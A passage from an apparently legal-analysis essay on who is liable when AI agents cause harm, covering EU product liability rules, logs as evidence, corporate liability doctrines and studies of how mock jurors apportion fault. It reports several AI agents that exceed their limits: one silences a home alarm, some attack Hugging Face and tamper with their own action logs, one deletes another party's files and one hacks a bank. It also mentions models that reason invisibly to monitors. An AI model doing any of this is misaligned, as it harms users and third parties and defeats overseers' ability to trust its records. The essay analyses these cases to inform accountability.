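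The injured person must show that the agent was defective, which means it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider the effect on the agent of any ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect results from software, or a lack of necessary safety updates, within its control. A developer that can still send updates has that control, so it could not escape liability by showing that the defect came from what the agent learned in the injured person's home.

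To get evidence from the developer, the injured person needs only enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as a plumber's report and readings from the heating meter. The court must then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. That could include logs, test results and complaints from other customers, and the court can require the developer to present them in an understandable form. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, calls the power to require an understandable presentation a significant change for countries with limited discovery.

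Even if the developer hands over everything and the files do not explain what happened, the court must presume a defect if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an "obvious malfunction" during ordinary use caused the damage. The developer would again argue that the agent was only saving money as instructed. The injured person's best answer is that no reasonable person expects a heating system to save money by silencing the alarm.

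If that fails, a more general presumption applies where a claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving a defect or its causal link to the damage, particularly because of technical complexity, and shows that the defect or the link is likely. The directive does not define "likely". German judges normally have to be firmly convinced of a fact, so a lower threshold could help a claimant there a great deal. The presumption might add little in Ireland, where a civil claimant already only has to show that a fact is more likely than not.

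She could also rely on evidence of what happened to other users. Chambers' *Defective by design* describes *Boston Scientific* (2015), in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a pacemaker could count as defective if it belonged to a group with an unusually high failure rate, without proof that the particular device was faulty. This reasoning suits AI models well because every customer may be using a copy of the same model. If the agent had silenced alarms in other homes, that would be evidence about hers, although the comparison might be harder to make if the agent had learned different things in each home.

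Once she establishes a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect, as a burst pipe is of a heating failure on a freezing night. The developer may try to rebut any of these presumptions, but it may be no more able than she is to explain what the agent did. If it cannot explain this, it would lose under this directive, unlike in Bathaee's example.

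The developer has one more defence, which frees it from liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. It would define the defect narrowly, as a tendency to silence alarms on cold nights that no known test could have revealed. The homeowner would define it as a tendency to take forbidden shortcuts, which researchers have been documenting for years. The wording seems to favour her, because a defect that could be discovered falls outside the defence even if nobody could fix it. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), which concerned the earlier directive, the Court of Justice also held that the relevant knowledge includes the most advanced research, provided it was accessible.

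If she wins, she can recover her medical costs, the income she lost because of her wrist and the cost of repairing the floor. She can also claim for the photographs, but only for financial loss, such as the cost of recovering the files, unless national law compensates for sentimental value. The directive excludes the computer because she used it only for work. It also excludes her work files, so it does not cover the income she lost without them. She would have to claim for those losses under ordinary German law, without the directive's presumptions.

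Companies cannot claim for their own losses because the directive protects only human beings, so Hugging Face could not have used it. The directive may also not have covered one of the models in that attack, which Forlini reported was an internal research prototype. If a developer has never supplied a model to anyone, the directive covers it only if the developer puts it into service in the EU.

### Where the directive applies

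EU governments must turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament adopted its law in October (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). As of 4 December, Austria still had no government bill before parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

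If the homeowner lived in a country that missed the deadline, she could not normally enforce the directive itself against a private company. National courts would still have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and she might be able to sue the state for losses caused by its delay.

The result may also vary between countries that meet the deadline. Finland excludes the defence based on the state of knowledge, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have proposed tests that are easier to meet than "excessive difficulties". Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows this, since it generally forbids countries from giving claimants more or less protection.

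### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A business harmed by an AI agent has to rely on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have covered businesses as well as individuals, and any type of loss that national law recognised, including purely financial loss and discrimination.

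The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose and preserve evidence about high-risk AI systems, in some cases before the victim had sued. If a company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. The court could also have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the system's behaviour if the claimant proved that the defendant was at fault, that the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced what the system did, and that the system's output or failure to act had led to the damage.

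Nobody can demonstrate that connection when a system is inexplicable, so the proposal would have filled a gap. It would have been less useful for proving fault, because its disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems, a legal category for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. A general-purpose agent that attacked another company during a test might well have fallen outside that category.

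### Logs and written reasoning

Good records can show what an AI agent did even if nobody can explain why. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes making the interaction log the main evidence in lawsuits over AI agents. The log is a timestamped record of the user's instructions, the agent's messages and intermediate reasoning, the tools it used and any approvals it received.

One of Yao's examples is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). A court could check in the log whether the sponsorship was a step towards what he had asked for, whether he had given the agent permission to spend money, and whether the agent had asked him to confirm. The court would not need to know why the agent agreed to it.

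But the log has to be accurate. Forlini reported that METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face attack and found that agents had tampered with records of their own actions. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, so they did not depend on the altered records. Few private claimants would have such access.

A court should therefore find out who could have changed each record. In the Munich case, the energy company's meter readings are better evidence than the agent's morning report, because the agent could not alter them. A log written by separate software would also be good evidence if the agent could not edit it.

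A model's written reasoning is useful but less reliable. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, it disclosed much more than the models' reports to users did. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The written reasoning may therefore leave out the steps that mattered.

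Incriminating reasoning should therefore carry more weight than innocent reasoning. If the heating agent wrote "the alarm would wake her, so I will disable it" and then disabled the alarm, its reasoning matches its action, and a malfunctioning sensor is unlikely to be the explanation. If its reasoning never mentioned the alarm, that would be weak evidence that the agent left it alone.

American courts can probably admit an AI agent's written reasoning as evidence. The hearsay rule excludes many out-of-court statements, but only those made by people, and courts have held that output generated entirely by a machine is not hearsay. A party using the reasoning as a true account of why the agent acted would still have to show that it was reliable.

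### When there is no record

American companies generally have to preserve evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If a company then loses electronic records, a federal judge may tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable to it only if it meant to deprive the other side of them. A developer that never recorded what its agents did, or routinely deleted its logs after a month, would usually face no such penalty. The EU's new directive has a similar weakness, because its disclosure rule covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal" and a developer that keeps no logs has none to disclose.

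Lawmakers could require companies to keep records of what their AI systems do. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically and that providers keep any logs under their control for at least six months. In 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. But under the product liability directive, a victim has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, so six months could easily be too short. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research recommended preserving agents' written reasoning, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

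Yao would go further and let missing or self-serving logs count against whoever controlled the logging. A court could treat them as evidence of a defective design, assume the missing records were unfavourable, or make that party prove its case. This would remove much of the advantage of keeping no records. Most companies could also comply fairly cheaply, since developers need logs to find faults anyway.

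Courts should be cautious about holding missing records against a company. Logs from a home or a therapy chatbot are very private, and storing them for years creates a target for thieves. Some developers release models that people run on their own computers, where the developer cannot record anything. Records can also disappear by accident. A fair rule would count a missing record against a company only if the company controlled the logging and a reasonable company would have kept the record. The court should then assume only what the record would probably have shown. If the heating agent's commands for that night were lost, the court could infer that the agent turned off the heating, but not that its developer had known it might.

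The rule would be harder to apply to a model that does most of its reasoning without writing anything down, because the developer has deleted nothing. A court could still ask why the developer let a model whose reasoning nobody could follow control an alarm without keeping a separate record of its commands. This argument would be close to Bathaee's proposal, and the homeowner could make it without knowing how the agent reasoned.

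## How are companies held responsible for decisions that outsiders cannot see into?

A large company is also an artificial agent that outsiders struggle to understand. Thousands of people contribute to its decisions, most of its records are confidential, and its pursuit of profit can conflict with what the public wants. Yet courts regularly hold companies liable, even for wrongs that require knowledge or intent. Most of the rules for doing so depend on finding a human whose knowledge or intent can count as the company's. This is a difficulty for the view, which some people hold, that the law could govern opaque AI systems in a similar way.

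### One guilty employee

American courts mainly hold companies responsible through *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), another name for an employer's vicarious liability. The U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909) extended it to crimes that require intent. The railroad's published rate for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was usually 23 cents per 100 pounds. Its managers secretly agreed to refund five cents of that to keep the customer from shipping by water, and such refunds were a federal crime. The trial court fined the assistant traffic manager $6,000 and the railroad $108,000.

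The railroad objected that its board had never authorised a crime and that the fine would punish innocent shareholders. The Court answered that a company can act only through its officers and agents, so their "knowledge and purposes" could count as the company's. It also reasoned that prosecuting individuals had failed to stop the refunds because the profits went to the railroads.

To convict a company, federal prosecutors generally have to show that an employee committed the crime in the course of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The employee can be junior and may have disobeyed instructions. Hasnas (2010), in *The Discordance of New York Central Jazz*, calls the 1909 decision behind this rule a serious mistake because criminal law is supposed to punish people for their own guilt. The rule treats a company that tried hard to prevent a crime the same as one that encouraged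 it, although prosecutors can consider the difference when deciding whether to bring charges.

### Adding up what employees know

Sometimes no single employee knows enough to be guilty. The First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) concerned a customer who withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000 but did not report these. The customer and two head tellers stood trial with the bank, but only the bank was convicted.

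The trial judge had told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew at work. If one employee knew part of the reporting rule and two others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved, reasoning that large companies divide information into compartments and should not escape liability because no single employee had all of it. To convict, the jury also had to find that the failure to report was wilful, either because an employee had acted wilfully or because the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties.

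Courts have used this doctrine, known as collective knowledge, only sporadically, according to Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026). In *USA v. Science Applications Intl* (2010), the D.C. Circuit threw out a judgment against a government contractor because the jury had received a similar instruction. The false claims statute required at least deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth. The judges objected to "piecing together scraps of innocent knowledge", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected* (2010). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had similarly warned in a 2007 securities case that the doctrine would bring back liability for negligence.

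The critics seem right about intent, since combining the thoughts of several innocent people does not produce a dishonest intent. They are less convincing about knowledge, because a company can choose how its staff share information. However, some companies have good reason to restrict that sharing. An investment bank's advisers are supposed to hide a client's takeover plans from the bank's own traders. If the law treated the bank as knowing everything its staff knew, an innocent trade could look like insider trading.

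An AI developer rarely has that excuse. If its testers have seen an agent use other people's passwords, the managers who sell the agent ought to hear about it. Collective knowledge would be a fair rule in that case, at least for compensation claims.

### Senior managers and failure to prevent

English law used to make large companies much harder to convict. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco supermarket advertised washing powder at a reduced price but charged a customer the full price after the cheaper packs ran out. The shop's manager had failed to check the shelves. The House of Lords held that Tesco was not guilty, because one shop manager among hundreds was not part of the company's "directing mind and will". Tesco could blame him as "another person", provided it had supervised him properly.

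This test favoured big organisations, whose leaders rarely handle the details. In 2018 a judge refused to revive fraud charges against Barclays, partly because even its chief executive and finance director lacked full authority over the deals in question.

Parliament has since widened the test. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a company was guilty of fraud, false accounting or another listed economic crime if a senior manager committed it while acting within their authority. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this rule to every criminal offence from 29 June 2026, according to CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The rule now covers computer hacking, for example, which was not on the earlier list. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) notes that the rule applies to companies of all sizes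 and that good compliance procedures are no defence.

Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a senior manager as anyone who plays a significant role in running a substantial part of the business, whatever their job title. An AI system could soon play such a role, but a company can be held liable through a senior manager only if that manager is an individual who has committed an offence. A company that let an AI system run a whole department would therefore have fewer people whose guilt could be attributed to it.

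The United Kingdom also has offences of failing to prevent a crime, which cover bribery, helping others to evade tax and, since September 2025, fraud. A large organisation is guilty of the fraud offence if an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone in charge knew about the fraud. The organisation can defend itself by proving that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none.

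This approach would suit AI agents because the company's defence depends on its precautions, not the agent's state of mind. But the existing offences require an associated person to have committed the underlying crime, and an AI agent is not a person. Parliament would need to create a new offence that defines the harmful act without any mental element, such as failing to prevent an AI agent from entering a computer without permission.

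### Intent in the company's systems

Australian courts can look for fault in the organisation itself. Under the country's Criminal Code, a company can be responsible for an intentional offence if its corporate culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach, or if it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. Culture includes policies, rules and practices as well as attitudes. Prosecutors have rarely used these provisions, perhaps because the culture of a large organisation is hard to prove. An employee, agent or officer must also have carried out the physical part of the offence, which makes the provisions a poor fit for conduct by software.

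Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, argues that a company's intentions show in the systems it adopts and operates, a theory she calls systems intentionality. Under this theory, a court can infer what the company intended from what a system was designed to do and what it regularly produced, without finding a guilty individual.

*Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024) illustrates the idea. An Australian college recruited students through agents known to mislead people, and the students took on government loans. The college used to phone new recruits to check that they wanted the course and, before they owed any fees, withdraw those who had not taken part. It dropped both safeguards, and its income rose. The High Court upheld the finding that the college had acted unconscionably, and members of the court drew on Bant's work.

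Her theory handles automation easily, because software can be part of a company's system just as a manual or a sales target can. If a lender rewarded its AI agent for signing up borrowers and removed the step in which a person checked whether borrowers could afford their loans, a court could reasonably infer what the lender wanted.

A misaligned system is a harder case because, by definition, it did something its makers did not intend. Its first break-in is weak evidence of the company's purposes. But a company that learns of the break-ins and keeps running the agent unchanged has made them part of how it does business, and Bant's theory gives a court a good way to reach that conclusion.

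### Directors and executives

Fining a company may not worry the people who run it, so the law sometimes holds them responsible too. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where *Caremark* (1996) established that directors must try in good faith to have a system that alerts them to serious problems. Liability is rare because a shareholder has to show that the board had no such system or consciously ignored its warnings.

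*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that such a suit can survive a motion to dismiss. Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it, although safe food was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors to proceed after two 737 MAX airliners crashed.

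Keeping control of agents is surely as important to an AI developer as food safety is to an ice cream maker. After the attack on Hugging Face, a shareholder of OpenAI would want to know whether the earlier warnings had reached the board and whether the company had any procedure for passing them on. But shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to OpenAI, not to Hugging Face. The duty is useful mainly because it gives directors a personal reason to ask for bad news.

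Victims and governments can also sue executives directly. To be liable, an executive must usually have taken part in the wrong, not just been in charge. The Florida Attorney General therefore alleges that Sam Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production and overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. According to the complaint, OpenAI had moved the launch to the day before a Google release and cut months of testing to a week. The claims against Altman include negligence, gross negligence and defective design, while a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation names only OpenAI. If Florida can prove that Altman overruled his staff, the court can judge a specific decision by a specific person, which is much easier than judging the behaviour of a neural network.

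Some criminal statutes go further and hold executives personally responsible. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem and had not done so. He was fined $250. That rule comes from food and drug law, and legislators would have to decide whether to apply it to the heads of AI companies.

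### When an AI system made the decision

These rules become harder to apply when software replaces the employee. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had not been watching the road, but she was also the only person present whom prosecutors could easily charge.

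Suppose an investment bank's AI trading agent finds a confidential memo about a client's takeover plans on the bank's server and buys shares in the target. The advisers who wrote the memo did not trade, and the traders who ran the agent had never seen it. If a human trader had read the memo and bought the shares, the bank would be in serious legal trouble.

Some philosophers think that a person's mind can extend to things that help it work, such as an address book or a calculator. Diamantis (2020), in *The Extended Corporate Mind*, applies this idea to companies, arguing that the law should sometimes treat a company as knowing what is on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide. On this view, the bank would have known about the takeover and meant to buy the shares.

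In a post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2019), he proposed that the law should treat a company using algorithms in place of employees as having the same state of mind as one whose employees behaved in the same way. Otherwise, he warned, companies will automate too early, because an algorithm's misconduct exposes them to less liability than an employee's. This is a strong argument, especially when the company has barely tested the system.

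But a company's servers may hold millions of documents that nobody has opened in years, and it would be odd to say the company knows what is in all of them. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) proposes formal measures of corporate knowledge for companies whose AI can find facts quickly. A simpler limit would be to count only the information the system used. For example, the agent's log might show that it opened the memo a minute before it bought the shares.

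*Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) also proposes treating some algorithms as employees when assigning liability, if the company substantially controls them and substantially benefits from them. A developer whose agents had escaped its restrictions would say that it had no control over them. Courts should probably ask instead whether it had the power to limit the agents and shut them down. Even then, the usual limits on an employer's liability would apply.

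Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, avoid giving the AI system or the company an imaginary mind. They would use three features of the system as evidence about the people behind it:

- its goals, including the reward used in training, as evidence of intent
- its predictions and risk warnings, as evidence of what its makers could foresee
- its safeguards, as evidence of how much care they took

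One proposal is to infer a developer's intent from the rewards used to train its AI system, much as courts infer a company's knowledge from its scattered reports and policies. A reward for getting around copyright protections would be good evidence that the developer intended infringement. A reward for keeping users engaged "at all costs" might show only recklessness or negligence.

For misaligned systems, goals are the weakest of the three kinds of evidence, because such a system may pursue something its developer never wanted. OpenAI rewarded high scores on a security test, but nobody could conclude from this that it wanted an attack on Hugging Face. The bank's agent had presumably been told to make money, as most traders are, so that instruction is weak evidence too.

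Risk warnings are more useful. Mukherjee and Chang compare a developer that ignores them to the tugboat owners in *The T.J. Hooper*, who had no working radios. They think the developer is arguably worse because it already has the warnings. The comparison is fair if the warning reached someone at the company, or if a reasonable company would have made sure it did. But they also suggest that a developer should know about any risk described in its training data. Modern models train on much of the public internet, so almost every risk would count as foreseeable.

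The argument about safeguards is the most convincing, though it is close to ordinary negligence. A court could ask why the trading agent had access to the advisers' files. The bank would struggle to answer, because it already kept its human traders away from those files.

### Proving what the company knew

Most of the evidence against the Bank of New England was mundane. An internal memo told branch managers to report multiple transactions that added up to more than $10,000 in a day. The branch manual and the reporting form contained similar instructions, and an auditor had discussed the subject with the head tellers. Simona Wong, a former teller, testified that one head teller knew McDonough's withdrawals had to be reported but once chose not to report him because he was "a good customer".

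AI companies produce the same kinds of evidence, and they publish some of it themselves. Florida relies on OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which the company acknowledged that the model might give "advice on committing crimes" in response to unsafe requests. Florida also cites press accounts in which employees described the testing of GPT-4o as rushed. At trial, the state would need documents or witnesses to support those accounts. LASST would need similar evidence for its allegation, reported by Law360, that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control.

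More witnesses may come forward. Axios reported in November 2026 that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their companies' strongest models can be safely released. If one of these companies released such a model and it hurt someone, the victim's lawyers would want to question those employees.

Employees' doubts would help to show that harm was foreseeable, but how much would depend on how specific they were. An engineer who told her manager that the model kept breaking out of its test environment would be a powerful witness in a case about hacking. A general fear that advanced AI is dangerous would prove much less. Even if the harm was foreseeable, the company might not have been careless, since it might have added safeguards after hearing the objections or had good reasons to disagree with them.

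Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat even unexpected conduct by an AI system as foreseeable, and as a sign that the safeguards were inadequate.

### The incentive not to look

A company may prefer not to run tests whose results could help its opponents in court. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of causing a $100 million accident, and a victim with no evidence of an internal warning would win 20% of the time. The company's expected damages are 10% × 20% × $100 million, or $2 million. Now suppose the company tests the agent, finds a flaw and partly fixes it, which reduces the chance of an accident to 4%. The test results show that the company knew about the remaining danger, so a victim would now win 80% of the time. Expected damages rise to $3.2 million, even though the expected harm has fallen from $10 million to $4 million.

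Testing made an accident 2.5 times less likely but made the victim four times more likely to win the case, so the company would pay more in expected damages even though its product was much safer. In general, testing reduces expected damages only if it cuts the chance of an accident by a larger factor than it raises the victim's chance of winning.

Product liability law partly solves this problem. Mukherjee and Chang point out that American courts can treat a seller as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. If the victim would win 80% of the time with or without the test, skipping it would cost the company $8 million in expected damages instead of $3.2 million. Similarly, the jury in the Bank of New England case could infer that the bank knew its duties if the bank had consciously avoided learning about them.

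Holding a developer responsible for tests it did not run works best when every competent company runs those tests. It does little for new and unusual tests, since a court can hardly blame a developer for not inventing them, yet these are the most likely to reveal misalignment that nobody has seen before. A developer that spends months looking for such behaviour and publishes what it finds also gives future claimants evidence that they would not have against a competitor that looked less hard.

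Strict liability would remove much of the problem, because victims would not need to prove what the company knew. If they could always show that the agent caused the accident, testing would cut the company's expected damages from $10 million to $4 million. A defence of reasonable procedures, like the one in the British fraud offence, also encourages companies to look for problems, because they need records of their precautions to use the defence.

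American evidence law generally stops claimants from using a safety improvement made after an accident, such as better monitoring at OpenAI, to prove that the company had been negligent before it. Many courts do not extend this protection to the investigation that led to the improvement. Extending it would encourage candour, but it could also deprive victims of the only clear account of what went wrong. A compromise would be to let claimants see such investigations but stop juries from treating the decision to investigate as a sign of fault.

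### How far the comparison goes

Corporate liability law depends on several things that an AI system may lack. A company cannot go to prison, as the Supreme Court acknowledged in 1909, but a court can take its property. Its managers want to keep their bonuses and reputations, and its shareholders want to keep their investment, so the threat of a large judgment can change what the company does. An AI system has no money of its own, and nobody has shown that the prospect of paying damages would reliably influence one.

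Companies are also less opaque than they appear, because their employees can explain decisions to a court, leave in protest or warn the authorities. Without Simona Wong, the jury might never have learned why nobody reported McDonough. If the bank had used AI agents as tellers, the case would have depended much more on the agents' logs and on whether anyone at the bank had read them.

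## Who pays when developer, deployer, user and victim all played a part?

The company behind an AI agent is often not the only party at fault. Suppose a restaurant owner asks an agent to fix his slow website, which shares a server with a neighbour's electronics shop. The server is full, so the agent deletes old files without asking. Most of them belong to the shop, and its owner loses $100,000. Nobody intended this, but the company that supplied the agent could have made it ask first, and the restaurant owner could have mentioned the shop's files. The shop owner managed the server and had ignored two emails recommending backups.

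The case comes from an experiment with mock jurors in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Once participants could no longer blame the AI itself, they put an average of 41% of the fault on the shop owner. How much he would receive depends on the state he sues in.

### The rules for dividing a loss

Under comparative negligence, a victim's damages fall in proportion to their own fault, so a shop owner who was 41% at fault for a $100,000 loss could recover at most $59,000. Most American states use some version of this rule, but many give the victim nothing once their share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%. A few states, including Maryland, still apply contributory negligence, under which a victim who was even 1% at fault usually recovers nothing.

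Liability rules also determine who bears the loss when one defendant cannot pay. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the victim bears the shortfall. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect all recoverable damages from any one liable defendant, which can then try to recover the others' shares.

Many US states limit joint liability without abolishing it. Texas generally makes a defendant jointly liable only if it bears more than half of the fault. California applies joint liability to economic losses, such as medical bills, but not to pain and suffering. Under English law, each party liable for the same damage is usually liable for all of it, and the EU's new product liability directive applies the same rule to companies liable under it.

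None of these rules gives the AI system a share, because it is not a legal person. A juror who thinks the AI was partly to blame therefore has to assign that blame to someone else.

### Where the AI's share goes

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four cases, all involving a loss of $100,000. One was the case of the deleted files. In the others, someone faked a kidnapping using a cloned voice, a man with kidney disease fasted on a friend's advice while following an AI diet plan, and an AI system leaked an unpublished novel. In every case, the same company had developed and deployed the AI.

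Participants first learned a simplified legal test of fault, which covered lack of care, causation and foreseeability. They then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI system. After learning that the AI could not legally bear fault, they divided it among the other three. Finally, each participant learned a randomly assigned set of rules for turning the percentages into money and divided the fault once more while a calculator showed the resulting amounts.

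In the first phase, 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one of their cases. They blamed it more often when the company had contributed to the harm. They did so in 40% of answers about the novel and 37% about the deleted files, compared with 16% about the kidnapping and 10% about the diet. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the files and did not blame the company separately, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". California's section 1714.46 bars companies from making roughly this argument, but jurors may think of it themselves.

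When participants could no longer blame the AI, they shifted much of its share of the blame to people other than the company. If the company should have absorbed that whole share, participants blamed the victim or user too much in 71 (73%) of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI. The extra blame went only to the victim in 23 of these 71 answers, only to the user in 31, and to both in 17.

Some of this is arithmetic. A participant who simply removes the AI and scales up the other shares to make 100% will raise the victim's share without thinking any worse of the victim. Measured against that kind of scaling, blame moved to the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers, or 27%. (The calculation is impossible for two participants' answers that gave the AI all the fault.)

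The lower figure is better evidence of what jurors tend to do. The higher one is useful to those who think a company should answer for everything its AI does, because it shows how often victims and users would lose out without such a rule. Neither figure cleanly measures the effect of excluding the AI, because the experiment had no group that divided the blame twice with the AI still included, and some participants may just have changed their minds.

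### A $100,000 book deal

In the case of the leaked novel, the author emailed his manuscript as an ordinary PDF, forgetting his publisher's advice to consider view-only links. The user, a friend who worked as an editor, uploaded it to an AI system to have it write his feedback. The company trained its AI on users' uploads unless they opted out, and the AI later reproduced long excerpts for strangers. The publisher cancelled a $100,000 deal. Three participants initially each put 10% of the fault on the author, 40% on the company, 35% on the user and 15% on the AI.

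After the researchers excluded the AI, one participant gave the AI's 15% share to the company, and a second scaled up the three remaining shares. The third assigned 25% to the author, 30% to the company and 45% to the editor, so the company's share fell by 10 points even though it had built the AI that leaked the novel.

The table compares what the author would receive under that last division with what he would receive if the company paid the AI's share. Comparative negligence also applies in every row except the last.

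| Rule | Author 10%, company 55%, editor 35% | Author 25%, company 30%, editor 45% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both defendants can pay | $90,000 | $75,000 |
| Joint and several liability, editor penniless | $90,000 | $75,000 |
| Joint liability only above 50% fault, editor penniless | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| Several liability, editor penniless | $55,000 | $30,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |

The juror's shift costs the author $15,000 if everyone can pay. It costs him $60,000 where joint liability starts above 50%, because the company's share drops below the threshold. Under contributory negligence, the shift makes no difference to him because his original 10% share of the fault already bars his claim, but it could bar the claim of a victim who started with no fault.

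Some states split a penniless defendant's share among the remaining parties, including the victim, in proportion to their fault. With the juror's figures, the company would then pay 30/55 of the loss, or about $54,500.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for people and companies that carelessly deploy or use generative AI, where their combined carelessness causes a single harm. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for some kinds of pollution. If the editor had no money, the proposal would raise the author's compensation from $30,000 to $75,000, but it would not restore the $15,000 he lost because the juror blamed him more. A judge could address that loss more directly by telling jurors to count the AI's conduct as the company's, much as an employer takes on an employee's share of fault. The experiment did not test such an instruction.

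One objection to the proposal is that jurors might find a rich company 1% at fault just to make it pay for everything. The last phase of the experiment tested for this. After participants learned about a rule with a threshold, 10 of 258 answers crossed it, nine in the victim's favour. In the comparison group, where participants didn't know about the thresholds, 3 of 131 answers crossed them. Across all the rules, the estimated shift towards the victim was 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). One participant raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51%. Another lowered the victim's from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before.

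Nguyen and colleagues conclude that jurors are unlikely to invent fault to help victims. The result is encouraging, but the researchers did not tell participants which parties could afford to pay, and real jurors may guess that an AI company has more money than a freelance editor. The participants also all had degrees, worked alone and heard no lawyers. Even if jurors assign fault fairly, joint liability would be hard on a small company that was only slightly careless.

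### Blame for a hacked bank

People's views of the AI itself depend heavily on who chose the harmful act. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five experiments with British and American participants, with 50 to about 160 people in each. In the main scenario, an AI system hacked a bank after a user gave it a request. Participants rated each party's blame and causal role on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could blame one party more without blaming another less.

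When the user misused the AI by telling it to hack the bank, participants gave him an average blame rating of 87 and the AI 47. When he only asked it to "generate money quickly" and it chose hacking by itself, he received 50 and the AI 74. The ratings were almost the same when the AI chose the goal as well. Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles, so that an AI told a man to make money and he decided to hack the bank. Participants gave him 94 and the AI 26. They mostly blamed whoever chose the crime, but they blamed a human more than an AI for the same choice.

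Another experiment added a developer that had not tested the AI's security properly. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the developer's blame rating was 82, the AI's 68 and the user's 36. The user's rating was significantly lower than in the earlier experiment, but the AI's was not. The user's rating fell further, to 28, when the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans. A user facing a lawsuit therefore has good reason to bring the developer into the case and to describe the technology in detail.

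In the misuse version, the developer had discovered that the AI could suggest attacks on banks and released it anyway. Participants gave this developer 78, about the same as the developer that had failed to test properly. This slightly eases the worry that companies will avoid testing to escape blame, though the two versions also differed in what the user had asked for. Both developers had clearly done something wrong, so the experiments do not show how people would judge a careful developer whose system hacked a bank anyway, which is the harder case for the law.

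These ratings are also not shares of fault. In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, participants learned a legal test and had to make their figures add up to 100%. They blamed the AI in only a quarter of their answers. How a court words the question may greatly affect the answer.

### Sorting cases by what the log shows

Yao would divide responsibility by how the human and the AI were working together. If the human controlled each step, the AI was a tool, and the usual rules about defective products and warnings apply. In joint planning, the human sets a goal and the AI chooses the means, or the AI advises and the human acts. In autonomous drift, the AI replaces the human's goal with one that nobody gave it.

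When a person acts on an AI's advice, the division of liability depends on what the person could check. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Yao would hold the lawyers mostly responsible if the system had told them to verify its citations, but the developer might be liable if the system had presented the invented decisions as real without warning.

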